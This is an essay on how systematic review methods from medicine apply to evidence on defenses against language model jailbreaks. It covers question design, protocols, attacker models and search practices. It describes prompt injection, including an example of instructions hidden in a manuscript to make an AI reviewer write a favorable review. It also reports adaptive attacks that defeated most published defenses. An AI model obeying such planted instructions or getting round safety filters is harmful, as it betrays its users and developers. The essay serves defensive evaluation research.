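# Applying systematic review standards to evidence on language model jailbreak defenses

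## Jailbreak defenses and the steps of a systematic review

A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to answer questions and carry out written requests. Its developer usually trains it to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers have proposed many defenses against jailbreaks, and most of the inventors report large benefits from their own tests. Judging whether the defenses work requires examining the whole body of studies. Medical researchers answer such questions with systematic reviews, which find, appraise and combine studies using methods that the reviewers fix and publish in advance.

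### Jailbreaks and the defenses against them

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a usual label for surveys in computer security), state the definition of a jailbreak formally. An attacker takes a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse and turns it into another input, to which the model returns a response R. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides that R fulfills the purpose of P. The judge compares R with the original request because the attacker's rewording may hide its purpose. Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A black-box attacker can only send messages and read the replies, while a white-box attacker can inspect the model's internal workings.

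Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, although the two share many techniques. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, to divert it from the user's task. For example, someone might hide a line in a scientific manuscript that tells any AI system reading it to write a favorable review. The victim is then the journal's referee, who only wanted a summary, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Not everyone separates the terms this way. *A Systematic Literature Review on LLM Defenses Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreaking* (Correia, Achjian and colleagues, 2026), which covers 88 studies, follows the US standards institute NIST in treating jailbreaking as a subclass of prompt injection. Anyone who compares defense studies therefore has to check which of the two problems each study tested.

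Most defenses belong to one of four families. One is safety training, which changes the model itself. A developer might collect thousands of harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model further on the pairs. Xu and colleagues found that this approach is among the most common. It adds little to the cost of each answer, but every new model needs its own round of training. Another is added instructions, which are much cheaper. The company behind a chatbot might write a rule against dangerous help into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before each conversation. But according to *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the effect depends heavily on the exact wording.

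The third family of defenses changes the input. A service might have a second model paraphrase every message before the main model receives it, in the hope of disrupting attacks that rely on particular words while preserving the meaning of honest questions. The last family, filters, blocks messages or replies instead of altering them. A small classifier might check each reply and substitute a standard apology whenever it detects weapon-making instructions; other filters check the user's message before the model sees it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls these external checks guardrails and points out that an attacker must get the exchange past the guardrail and make the model produce the harmful content at the same time.

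Jailbreak defenses don't divide neatly into families. Xu and colleagues sort them into five classes by the stage at which they act, including one for methods that alter how the model picks its next word. Hong and colleagues first divide defenses into those that detect an attack and those that neutralize it. A commercial product may well combine defenses from several families, in which case a study of one defense on a model with no others describes a setup that few people use.

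### Attack success and false refusal

Researchers usually score a defense by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge scores the attack as successful. Suppose a team tries an attack on 200 harmful requests. Without the defense, the judge counts 120 successes, an ASR of 60 percent. With the defense, it counts 30, an ASR of 15 percent. The team can correctly describe this as a fall of 45 percentage points or as a reduction by three quarters.

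A system that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless, so evaluating a defense also requires measuring false refusal, which happens when the defended system refuses or blocks a harmless request. Wang and colleagues measure it as the share of harmless queries that a guardrail wrongly flags. They also measure the extra delay before an answer and the extra GPU memory used.

False refusals matter more than the percentages suggest, because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose the team in the invented example also sends 500 harmless requests. The undefended model refuses 10 of them (2 percent) and the defended one refuses 60 (12 percent). On a service that receives a million messages a day, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts, the defense would prevent about 450 successful jailbreaks a day and refuse about 100,000 additional harmless requests, or some 220 for every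 jailbreak it stops. This assumes the test requests resemble ordinary traffic, which they may not. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad the prevented answers would have been, which the ASR doesn't measure.

Hong and colleagues tested nine jailbreak defenses and found that some made the model worse at ordinary tasks, and that a defense could turn a safe response into a harmful one.

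### Why medicine adopted the systematic review

Researchers have collected and sifted earlier studies for centuries. Clarke (2018), in *Partially systematic thoughts on the history of systematic reviews*, cites James Lind's 1753 treatise on scurvy as an early example. Lind surveyed earlier publications and remarked that he first had "to remove a great deal of rubbish". Karl Pearson pooled studies of a typhoid vaccine in 1904, and Gene Glass named the statistical combination of studies "meta-analysis" in 1976.

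For most of the twentieth century, a doctor who wanted to know whether a treatment worked read a review article by an expert, who had chosen the studies in whatever way seemed sensible. In 1987 Cynthia Mulrow showed that such articles in the leading general medical journals usually ignored basic scientific principles. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* describes more damaging evidence from 1992, when Elliott Antman, Thomas Chalmers and others compared 30 years of expert advice on heart attacks with what the accumulated trials would have shown at each date. The trials could have shown a benefit from clot-dissolving drugs 13 years before more than half of the experts recommended them. The pooled trials also showed that one class of drugs against irregular heartbeat increased deaths.

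One of those clot-dissolving drugs, streptokinase, became the standard example. Clarke, Brice and Chalmers (2014) describe it in *Accumulating Research*, drawing on a 1992 analysis by Joseph Lau and colleagues. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients gave a pooled odds ratio for death of 0.74, so the odds of dying were about a quarter lower with the drug. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 0.92, which made chance alone an unlikely explanation. Researchers nevertheless ran 25 more trials through 1988, with another 34,542 patients, and the estimate hardly changed.

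Boesen and Gluud (2024) dispute this moral in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*. They reanalyzed the trials with a stricter technique that their own research unit devised, and found that the evidence became conclusive only after the two largest trials, GISSI and ISIS-II, had already started. They also judged that the largest earlier trials differed too much in method, and had too high a risk of bias, to be validly pooled. This seems a good objection to the charge that the later trials were wasteful. It is a much weaker defense of the textbooks, since the Antman team still found reviews in 1992 that omitted the treatment or described it as experimental. The dispute also shows why reviewers now appraise studies before pooling them, because combining many flawed trials gives a precise answer that may be wrong.

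Cochrane, a nonprofit network founded in 1993, grew out of this work. It prepares systematic reviews of health care and publishes the handbook on how to conduct them. The network is named after Archie Cochrane, a British doctor. He had criticized his profession for never organizing a critical, regularly updated summary of all its relevant randomized trials, according to *Introduction*, the handbook's opening chapter (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024).

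### The steps of a clinical review

A systematic review begins with a question, which reviewers of treatments usually build from four parts known as PICO: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. In a review of streptokinase, for example, the question could be whether the drug, compared with a placebo, reduces deaths among adults in the month after a heart attack.

Next the reviewers write a protocol. Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) explain in *Starting a review* that it has to come early because reviewers often know some of the studies already, and that knowledge can sway which trials they admit and which outcomes they compare. So they commit in advance to the rules for including a study, the search, the tool for assessing bias, the statistical methods and a short list of subgroups. The list is short because anyone who divides the patients in enough ways will eventually find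 a group in which the drug appears to work very well.

The search aims to find every eligible study, in any language and whether or not a journal has published it. If trials with disappointing results tend to go unpublished, a search limited to journals will make a drug look better than it is. At least two people then independently check each candidate against the inclusion rules and resolve their disagreements. They also need to distinguish reports from studies. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) defines a report as a document and a study as the investigation behind it. One study may have several reports, so a reviewer who treats each report as a separate study counts the same patients more than once.

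In data extraction, the reviewers copy details from each study onto a prepared form, such as how many patients received the drug, how many the placebo, and how many in each group died. Then they assess the risk of bias, the danger that a study's design or reporting pushes its result away from the true value. They check whether patients were assigned to the drug at random, whether the doctors knew which patients had received it, and whether any patients dropped out and were left out of the count.

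In the synthesis step, reviewers calculate a weighted average of the studies' results if the studies are similar enough, giving more weight to the more precise ones. They also examine heterogeneity, the variation between results beyond what chance would produce. If the studies differ too much for an average to mean much, the reviewers describe the results without one. They then rate the certainty of the evidence. Most use GRADE, a scheme for stating how confident they are that the estimated effect is close to the true one.

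The last step is to write the report. PRISMA 2020 is a checklist of 27 items that the report should contain, from the full search strategy to the reviewers' competing interests. Page and colleagues warn against using it to measure how well a review was conducted. The warning is needed because a team can conduct a review carelessly and still report every item.

Although the steps are listed in order, reviewers go back and forth between them in practice. For example, they may refine the extraction form once they have agreed on what makes a study trustworthy. Cochrane does not publish reviews by a single author, and it refuses money from companies with an interest in the result. There is some debate about whether experts in the treatment belong on the team. Lasserson and colleagues mention the argument that experts arrive with preconceptions, but they favor mixed teams because an outsider may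 misunderstand how the treatment is given or what its outcomes mean.

### A precedent in software engineering

Computing has already borrowed this method from medicine. *Procedures for Performing Systematic Reviews* (Kitchenham, 2004) adapted three medical guidelines for software engineers and grouped the steps into planning, conducting and reporting. *Guidelines for performing Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (Kitchenham, 2007) is a fuller version. The motive was much the same as in medicine. Kitchenham quotes the computer scientist Richard Hamming's 1968 complaint that people in computing "stand on each other's feet", whereas Newton stood on the shoulders of giants.

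The 2007 guidelines cite a comparison that scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the research practices of other fields resemble those of software engineering. Education and nursing each scored 0.83, and clinical medicine scored 0.17. Software engineers can seldom run randomized trials or keep participants from knowing which technique they are using, and the skill of the participants affects the result. Kitchenham therefore also took advice from the social sciences.

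She argues that "not using the intervention" is an inadequate description of a control group, because people who learn a new technique also receive training, and the training alone may explain the improvement. Calling the control model in a jailbreak study "undefended" is inadequate for a similar reason. That model has usually been through its developer's safety training, and much of what the added defense can achieve depends on how extensive that training was.

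Defense studies have an advantage over studies in either field because a researcher can send the same harmful requests to the same model with and without the defense. A patient gets either the drug or the placebo, so nobody can know how that patient would have done with the other. Hong and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with 100 requests and matched the results for each one, so they could see a defense backfire on particular requests rather than only compare two averages.

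### Where the transfer is hard

The most serious difference from medicine is that attackers deliberately adapt to the defense. The black-box attackers whom Xu and colleagues describe observe the model's refusals and revise their inputs accordingly, and a white-box attacker can also inspect the model's internals while doing so. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but not deliberately, and blood clots do not adapt to streptokinase at all.

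The formal definition in Wang and colleagues shows what this does to the numbers. They write the attacker's goal as a maximum (strictly, a supremum) over all possible inputs P:

sup over P of Pr[ Judge(R, G) = true ],

where G is the harmful objective and R is the model's response to P. A study measures success only for the inputs that somebody tried. If the judge is accurate, the measured rate can equal what the best possible attacker would achieve or fall short of it, and it cannot exceed it. In the invented example above, an ASR of 15 percent means that one attack succeeded on 30 requests. It is no evidence that the other 170 are out of reach for an attacker who knows about the defense and has time to adjust to it. Random allocation, medicine's main protection against bias, does not help here, because the trouble lies in which attacks the researchers ran.

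Systematic reviews are also slow compared with model development. Cumpston and colleagues report that a full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol, while developers replace their models within months. The streptokinase trials also stretched over many years, but human hearts worked the same way throughout, whereas language models change from one generation to the next. A defense that consists of safety training is lost when that model is replaced. A filter can be moved to the new model, but it will have to handle different replies and probably different attacks. Even a good result may not carry over. Hong and colleagues found that an attack sometimes fails only because the model is unable to carry out the reworded request, and a more capable model may manage it.

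The inventors of each defense reported most of the effectiveness figures that Correia and colleagues catalog, and they chose the models, attacks and judges themselves. Some teams have compared several defenses under the same conditions, but these comparisons cover only a small part of the literature. Xu and colleagues tested five defenses, and Hong and colleagues tested nine. Evidence from medicine gives some reason to expect that later tests will find smaller effects. Clarke, Brice and Chalmers cite an analysis of 85,000 meta-analyses in which early trials tended to overestimate the effect of a treatment. The possible causes they suggest are a favorable choice of patients and the slow or missing publication of disappointing results. Even honest inventors can overestimate a defense if they test it against the same attacks they used to develop it.

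## Setting the question and the protocol

A systematic review of whether jailbreak defenses work needs a question precise enough to determine which studies to include. Most of the clinical PICO format (population, intervention, comparator, outcome) carries over, but it has no obvious place for the attacker. This matters because a defense can work against one attacker and fail against another.

### From patients to models

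The population in a clinical question is a group of patients with some condition. In a defense review, it is a particular version of a model and a set of harmful requests, since one model may fully answer a request that another refuses. The intervention is the defense and its settings, which matter just as a drug's dose does. A filter that blocks any message it rates as more than 30 percent likely to be harmful will stop more attacks, but also more harmless questions, than the same filter set at 90 percent.

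The comparator is the same version of the model without the added defense. This baseline can change over the years. *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address* (Thomas, Kneale and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of programs to help pregnant women stop smoking, in which the "usual care" in recent trials was equivalent to the treatment tested in older trials. Likewise, a model released today may already have had the kind of safety training that an earlier paper tested as a new defense.

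The review has four outcomes: attack success rate (ASR), false refusals, reduced performance on ordinary tasks, and added expense and delay. McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped*, ask clinical reviewers to name at least one benefit and one harm among their critical outcomes and to include no more than seven outcomes in the final rating, so four is within their limit.

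### Why the attacker needs a separate entry

Access to the model, knowledge of the defense, and budget describe an attacker well enough for a review. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) places a third level of access between black-box and white-box, at which the attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible words. Knowledge runs from not knowing that a defense exists to knowing its full design. Budget covers attempts, computing time and human effort.

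Some researchers already report all this. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that act on the user's input, specifies an attacker who can only query the model, does not know which defense is in place, and uses public jailbreaks without changing them. Readers can therefore tell which attackers the results cover. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to actions, notes that testing a fixed attack against a fixed defense cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defense.

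Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported an ASR near zero, using attackers who adapted to each defense and had ample computing power. The ASR rose above 90 percent for most of them. The comparison is cleanest for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, two defenses against prompt injection, because the team ran fixed and adaptive attacks on the same benchmark. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, and the adaptive attack more than 95 percent. Against RPO, an optimized instruction meant to stop jailbreaks, two adaptive methods reached ASRs of 96 and 98 percent.

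Both sets of numbers can be correct. A company whose users mostly copy old jailbreaks from forums might reasonably care about the low one. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large resources to learn whether each defense could be broken. To measure how hard a defense is to break, a researcher has to vary the attacker's budget. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) does this for a different attack, planting false passages in a document collection. It treats the number of planted passages as a dose and measures how fast the risk rises with it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines a defense against people who train a copy of a model on its answers. Changing only the attacker's query budget, or one feature of the interface, changed the conclusions about that defense.

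The attacker also affects the comparator. In the invented example, the defense cut the ASR from 60 to 15 percent on 200 requests. Suppose the same model, filter and requests now face an attacker who knows how the filter works and can make 500 attempts at each request. If this attacker succeeds on 190 requests without the filter and 170 with it (also invented numbers), the undefended model does worse too, and the filter's benefit shrinks from 45 percentage points to 10. A reviewer who compared the new defended ASR of 85 percent with the old undefended 60 percent would conclude that the filter makes jailbreaks more common. A static test can give both versions of the model identical inputs, but an adaptive attacker will send them different ones, so a fair comparison gives the attacker the same budget against each.

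A clinical reviewer might object that the attacker belongs under population. McKenzie and colleagues include the setting of care there, alongside age and severity of disease. They cite a review of hip protectors that planned separate comparisons for people in institutions and people living at home. An attacker looks like part of a model's setting, since the users of a public chatbot are anonymous strangers, while those of an internal company tool are mostly employees.

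The objection holds for access and budget but not for knowledge of the defense. A patient's age and ward are fixed before anyone gives a drug, and they mean the same in both arms of the trial. An attacker who has studied the filter can use that knowledge only in the arm that has the filter, so this property depends on the intervention. A separate entry also has a practical justification, because the eligibility criteria of Correia and colleagues cover the defense, the type of model, the language and whether the text is free to read, but not the attacker. Still, a reviewer who recorded all three properties under population would lose very little.

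### A full question and its rules

A complete question for a review of filters might be:

> How much does adding a filter to text-only chat models change the attack success rate on harmful requests and the rate of false refusals, compared with the same version of the model without the filter? The attacker can only send messages and read replies, knows how the filter works, and may make up to 1,000 attempts at each request.

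The figure of 1,000 is invented, and a real team would have to justify its choice.

The entry rules below admit studies of attackers with any knowledge and budget. Excluding every study with a weaker attacker might leave the review almost empty, because Nasr and colleagues report that researchers no longer test most defenses against strong adaptive attackers. McKenzie and colleagues also warn against rules of this kind, such as requiring a recent diagnostic test that older trials could not have used. Thomas and colleagues separate the PICO that decides which studies enter a review from the PICO that defines each comparison inside it. Under this approach, only results from attackers who match the question count toward its answer, and tests with fixed attacks go into a separate comparison.

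| Element | Include | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Model and requests | A named version of a text model; an identifiable set of harmful requests | Image or audio models; unknown version |
| Defense | A filter on messages, replies or both, with its settings | A filter tested only in combination with another new defense |
| Comparator | The same version and system prompt, without the filter | A different model, or figures copied from another paper |
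| Attacker | A user who can only send messages and read replies | A third party who plants instructions; anyone with access to the internals |
| Outcomes | Any study that measured attack success or false refusals, even if the report omits the numbers | Studies that measured neither |
| Report | Any language; journal article, conference paper or preprint | None |

The outcomes row follows the clinical rule that a study should not be excluded for a missing result, since researchers may have left the result out because it was disappointing. The table also omits Correia and colleagues' requirement that a study propose a defense as well as test one. That requirement would exclude studies like that of Nasr and colleagues, who tested other people's defenses and proposed none, and such independent tests are the evidence a reviewer should most want to keep.

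### Separate questions for jailbreaks and prompt injection

The attacker row excludes prompt injection because it calls for different defenses, outcome measures and harmless test cases. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, defends against prompt injection by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material, to keep the model on the user's task. In a jailbreak the user's request is the attack, so repeating it would be no defense. A jailbreak succeeds when the model gives harmful help, whereas a prompt injection may succeed when the model forwards a private file or sends an email that its user never authorized. Harmless test cases for a prompt injection defense have to check whether the model still completes the user's task.

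Correia and colleagues cover both problems in one review, which makes searching efficient because many authors use the terms interchangeably. Thomas and colleagues defend such broad reviews. They quote Gene Glass, who answered the complaint that these reviews mix apples and oranges by saying that "comparing apples to apples is trivial". His argument supports studying why results differ, but it does not justify averaging an ASR for weapons questions with an ASR for stolen files.

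### What the protocol has to fix

*Preferred reporting items for systematic review and meta-analysis protocols (PRISMA-P) 2015 statement* (Moher, Shamseer et al., 2015) lists 17 items that a protocol should contain, including the question in PICO form, the eligibility rules, the outcomes in order of priority, the conditions for pooling results and a plan for recording amendments. None of the 17 items covers attackers, so a reviewer of jailbreak defenses has to state in the eligibility rules which attackers are eligible.

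The protocol should rank the outcomes before the reviewer sees any results, because a defense can improve one outcome while worsening another. A filter that lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 40 percentage points and raises false refusals by 10 can look like a success or a failure, depending on which outcome is ranked first. The protocol must also specify whether the ASR counts requests or individual attempts. It should include only a few subgroup analyses, and two good candidates are whether the attacker knew the defense and whether the defense's inventors ran the test.

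A review needs a rule for choosing among results when one paper reports many. Suppose a paper tests one filter on four models with five attacks and two judges, which yields 40 ASRs. A reviewer free to choose among them could pick those that favor a preferred conclusion. McKenzie and colleagues recommend either taking one result per study for each comparison, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on the results, or using a statistical method that accounts for results from the same participants. A reviewer of defenses can easily set such a rule for models and judges, for example by taking the newest model and preferring human judges to automated ones.

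Choosing an attack is more awkward. The natural choice is the eligible attack with the highest attack success rate, since a real attacker would use whatever works, but that choice depends on the results. It seems defensible if the protocol states the rule in advance and the reviewer applies it both with and without the defense. Even so, the more attacks a team tries, the worse its defense is likely to look.

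### Where to register it

Registration gives a protocol a public date, so readers can compare the plan with the finished review. The best-known register is PROSPERO, which held over 325,000 records when it relaunched, according to the University of York's *A new and improved PROSPERO website has been launched!* (2025). PROSPERO's *Inclusion criteria* require an outcome clearly relevant to human health and exclude reviews of studies done only in vitro. An ordinary review of jailbreak defenses would almost certainly fail the health requirement, even though some of the answers that defenses block could lead to injuries.

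*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* used simulated conversations between patients and models in 12 clinical scenarios, and a review of such studies might qualify for registration in PROSPERO. PROSPERO does accept reviews about AI. For example, it has registered *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, a protocol for a review of systems that sort clinical referral letters.

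Pieper and Rombey (2022), in *Where to prospectively register a systematic review*, compared five registers and found that only PROSPERO restricts which subjects a review can cover. Two of the others charged a fee. The Open Science Framework, run by a nonprofit, was free and accepted any type of study, but nobody there checked the entries. It now offers a form that van den Akker, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing the transparency of systematic reviews*, designed for reviews in any discipline. Reviewers use it to report how far the review has progressed and whether any of them co-wrote a study that is likely to be included. The second item is useful here because many people qualified to review jailbreak defenses have also developed one.

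Reviewers of language model research don't always register their protocols. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability in language model applications, had a protocol before its search began but didn't register it, which it lists as a limitation. The protocol for *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in safety evaluation, is available only on request.

### How often reviewers depart from the plan

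Evidence from medicine suggests that a protocol restrains reviewers only partly. *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process* (Kirkham, Altman and Williamson, 2010) compared 288 Cochrane reviews with their protocols. In 64 of them (22 percent) the outcomes didn't match, and in 48 the mismatch involved a primary outcome. When asked why, reviewers could recall a reason for 28 of the reviews, and in eight of those they had made the change after seeing trial results. None of the eight reviews disclosed this. Outcomes that reviewers had added or promoted were 1.66 times as likely to show a statistically significant result as unchanged ones (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49).

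Siebert, Caquelin and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication*, checked 194 reviews from 2018 for changes to any element of the question or to the eligible types of study. They found changes in 54.6 percent of Cochrane reviews and 67.0 percent of others. The two groups differed more in disclosure, with 42.6 percent of changes unreported in Cochrane reviews and 95.8 percent in the others. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation*, which covers a form of light therapy, found departures in 29 of 129 registered reviews and major ones in only six. The three studies counted different things, so the percentages don't show a trend, but they do show that undisclosed changes are common even when the protocol is public.

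In Siebert and colleagues' sample, an average of 31 months passed between protocol and publication, and new kinds of jailbreak attack and defense could easily appear in that time. Jailbreak researchers might therefore object that their field moves too fast to fix a question early. This is a good argument against protocols that name particular products or attacks, but a weaker one against a protocol that defines attackers by access and knowledge, because "can only send messages and knows how the filter works" will still describe some attackers in three years. A limit of 1,000 attempts will become outdated sooner, since attempts get cheaper.

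Reviewers can also change a protocol openly. In their form, van den Akker and colleagues suggest screening 100 search results as a pilot, updating the registration, extracting data from ten sources, and updating it again. Under the referral-letter protocol, a dated log will give the reason for each amendment and its expected effect on the findings. Such a log would also suit a review that is regularly updated. Thomas and colleagues ask whether results from the included studies could have influenced the change. By that test, reviewers could add a category for a new kind of attack, but could not drop one because a promising filter failed in it. The field's speed may even strengthen the case for committing early, because new models, attacks and judges give a reviewer more results to choose from.

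A harder problem is that anyone planning such a review now probably knows that adaptive attackers defeated most of the defenses Nasr and colleagues tested, and will define the eligible attackers with that result in mind. Registering the protocol cannot remove this influence, but the protocol can list the studies the team had read before it chose its question.

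## Finding studies in databases, preprints and curated lists

Once the protocol is public, the reviewers search for studies. Medical reviewers can use databases whose staff label each trial by drug and disease, but research on jailbreak defenses has no such index. Authors often post a paper first on arXiv, a free server for preprints (papers that have not yet passed peer review). The paper may later appear at a conference on machine learning, language processing or computer security, or nowhere else. Searching only one of these places will miss studies, and Correia and colleagues' review of 88 studies gives a rough idea of how many.

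### What a single database missed

The team ran one search in Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed publications. The search matched papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for the technology, such as "LLM", "generative AI" or "transformer", and either "prompt injection" or a word beginning with "jailbreak". It returned 217 records. The team then added papers that the standards institute NIST cites on prompt injection defenses in its report on attacks against AI, which brought the total to 250 different papers.

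Of the 250 papers, the team removed 154 because they did not propose and test a defense, 18 because they concerned models that handle more than text, and seven because they were not in English or not free to read. That left 71. The team then added 17 from elsewhere, saying they covered important strategies missing from the initial set.

According to the review's flow diagram, 52 of the 88 included studies came from Scopus, 19 from NIST's references and 17 from the late additions. The database search therefore missed 36 of the 88, or 41 percent. Three of the late additions are attacks that other researchers use as benchmarks, and they do not seem to meet a criterion that requires a defense. Without them, the share is 33 of 85, or 39 percent. The true share is probably higher, because any eligible study not found through Scopus, NIST or the team is missing from both the count of missed studies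 and the total.

Preprints explain much of the gap. The review's bibliography lists 11 of the 17 late additions as preprints, which a database of peer-reviewed work would not normally contain. The other six had appeared in a journal or at a conference. One is a 2023 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Xie and colleagues, whose title mentions both jailbreaks and ChatGPT. The search may have missed this article because "ChatGPT" was not among the search terms.

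The review included preprints only if NIST had cited them or the team already knew of them, which excluded preprints by obscure groups. Referees catch some errors, which is a reasonable argument for searching only peer-reviewed work, but this review did not limit itself to such work. The additions also depended on someone noticing that a strategy was missing, which is difficult if they have never heard of it. The review describes its studies as available by August 2025, but two of the 17 have arXiv numbers from September and October of that year.

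### The review against AMSTAR 2

Medical researchers judge the quality of a finished review with AMSTAR 2, a checklist of 16 questions published in 2017. Seven of the questions cover "critical domains". A review with more than one serious flaw in these domains gets the lowest confidence rating, "critically low".

The protocol is one critical domain, and reviewers get full credit only if they registered or published it in advance. Correia and colleagues describe a protocol from their planning phase but don't link to it, so nobody can check whether the rules changed during the review. The search is another critical domain, and the minimum is to search two databases, report the search terms and justify any restrictions on which publications count. The team printed its entire search string, which many surveys in this field do not, but it searched only one database. It used Google Scholar only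 to choose the keywords.

AMSTAR 2 also requires at least two people to select the studies independently. The review has eight authors, who do not state how many people screened each paper. Reviewers should also list the papers they excluded after reading them in full, with a reason for each, but this review gives only totals per reason. Most seriously, the team did not assess risk of bias. It copied each defense's reported results into its tables without rating how trustworthy the study was. The team complains in its general guidelines that papers often omit whether a person or a model judged the attacks, but it does not use this to rate individual studies.

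By these standards, the review warrants critically low confidence. That rating is harsh, because AMSTAR 2 is for reviews of health treatments, and Correia and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether NIST's classification covers existing defenses. For that purpose, even a badly run test of a new kind of defense shows that the kind exists, and bias in its results hardly matters. However, the team also advises developers to consider safety training and filters in most situations, because both can substantially reduce attack success. That claim about effectiveness rests on figures that nobody appraised.

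### Other surveys that call themselves systematic

Authors in this field use the word "systematic" for very different practices. Hong and colleagues cover 272 papers in a section titled "Systematic Literature Review". Earlier surveys and "curated security bibliographies" guided the collection, and the section includes no search terms or count of exclusions. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) is called a "survey" in its title and a "systematic literature review" in its abstract.

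*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists four databases and the main search terms but does not report how many records the search found. Studies were chosen partly by citation impact. This puts newer papers at a disadvantage, so a review could include a well-known defense but miss a later paper showing that it fails.

Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, are much more open about their method. They searched four sources, including arXiv, and their flow diagram accounts for every record. But at the full-text stage they dropped 106 papers for lacking "substantial discussion", using what they call a subjective analysis, which another team could not repeat. Although their search covered preprints, it missed 42 of the 198 papers they included (21 percent), which they found only by following up the references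 of papers they had already selected.

The review that best documents its selection covers attacks rather than defenses. For *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) searched six sources and logged the date and results of each search. A second reviewer checked the selection and independently agreed with 40 of the 45 classifications of attack methods. Oddly, they report keeping 56 of 60 unique records, whereas Moia and colleagues kept fewer than one in twelve of the records they screened. Li and colleagues probably discarded most of the irrelevant papers before they began counting.

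Ambrosino presents a review of 56 papers as the first systematic review of prompt injection, while Correia and colleagues call theirs the first on defenses against it. The table compares the searches, using the number of records left after removing duplicates where the reviewers report it.

| Review | Sources searched | Records screened | Included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correia and colleagues | Scopus; NIST's references | 250 | 88 |
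| Ambrosino | Databases including ACM Digital Library, ScienceDirect and Web of Science | 207 | 56 |
| Moia and colleagues | ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore, Google Scholar, arXiv | 2,003 | 198 |
| *EvalSafetyGap* | Eleven, including arXiv, OpenReview, Scopus and Web of Science | 2,207 | 373 |
| Li and colleagues | Six, including arXiv, OpenReview and the ACL Anthology | 60 | 56 |
| Hong and colleagues | Earlier surveys and bibliographies | Not reported | 272 |

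These reviews address different questions, so a larger number does not mean a better search. *EvalSafetyGap* has the widest search in the table and covers far more than jailbreaks, but it leaves independent screening by a second person to future updates.

### Where a fuller search would look

PRISMA-S, a 2021 extension of the PRISMA checklist, has 16 items on how to report a search. Reviewers should name every database and website they used, copy each search exactly as they ran it, and give the date and the number of records. They should also report whether they followed citations or contacted researchers. Like PRISMA, PRISMA-S covers only reporting, but its items on websites, citations and personal contacts are useful here because much of the evidence on jailbreak defenses is outside bibliographic databases.

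For the previous section's question about filters, arXiv is the obvious starting point. OpenReview, where several machine learning conferences conduct peer review in public, is worth searching separately because some of those conferences leave rejected submissions online, and some of these may report disappointing results that appear nowhere else. The ACL Anthology holds the papers of the main language processing conferences. Security researchers tend to publish elsewhere, such as at USENIX Security and the conferences of the professional societies IEEE and ACM, so a search confined to machine learning could miss work by the people most practiced at breaking defenses.

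System cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models to describe their tests and safeguards, may be the only public account of a defense that millions of people use. They belong to the grey literature, meaning documents that appear outside journals and conferences. *EvalSafetyGap* tracked 24 grey-literature records, kept 11 for context and left them out of its count of 373 studies. It treats a system card as authoritative on the tests a company says it ran, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. A review of defenses could follow the same rule and admit a system card as a study only if it reports results with and without the defense.

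Code repositories mainly give reviewers more information about studies they have already found. Correia and colleagues found that 54 of the 88 studies they reviewed (61 percent) had released at least some code. A repository may contain corrections, or settings that the paper omits, such as the score above which a filter blocks a message.

The search terms need as much thought as the sources. Correia and colleagues' string would miss a paper on "content moderation" or "guardrails" that never uses the words "jailbreak" or "prompt injection". Moia and colleagues combined six terms for models, including "ChatGPT", with 16 for security, some as broad as "risk" and "privacy". They screened about 13 records for each study they kept from the search, while Correia and colleagues screened about four Scopus records for each one they kept. The topics differ, so the string accounts for only part of the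 gap, but anyone who broadens a search should expect a similar increase in screening.

Following citations forward, from each included study to the later papers that cite it, matters more here than in most fields. A paper that reports breaking a defense will almost always cite the paper that proposed it, even if the two use different terms. Reviewers who only follow references backward will find the earlier work behind a defense but miss the later papers that report breaking it.

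### arXiv's restriction on review papers

Reviewers also search for earlier reviews, to check their references and avoid repeating work. This became harder on October 31, 2025, when arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. In the announcement, quoted by 404 Media, arXiv said that language models made papers without new results "fast and easy to write" and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles. It described the change as stricter enforcement of old rules.

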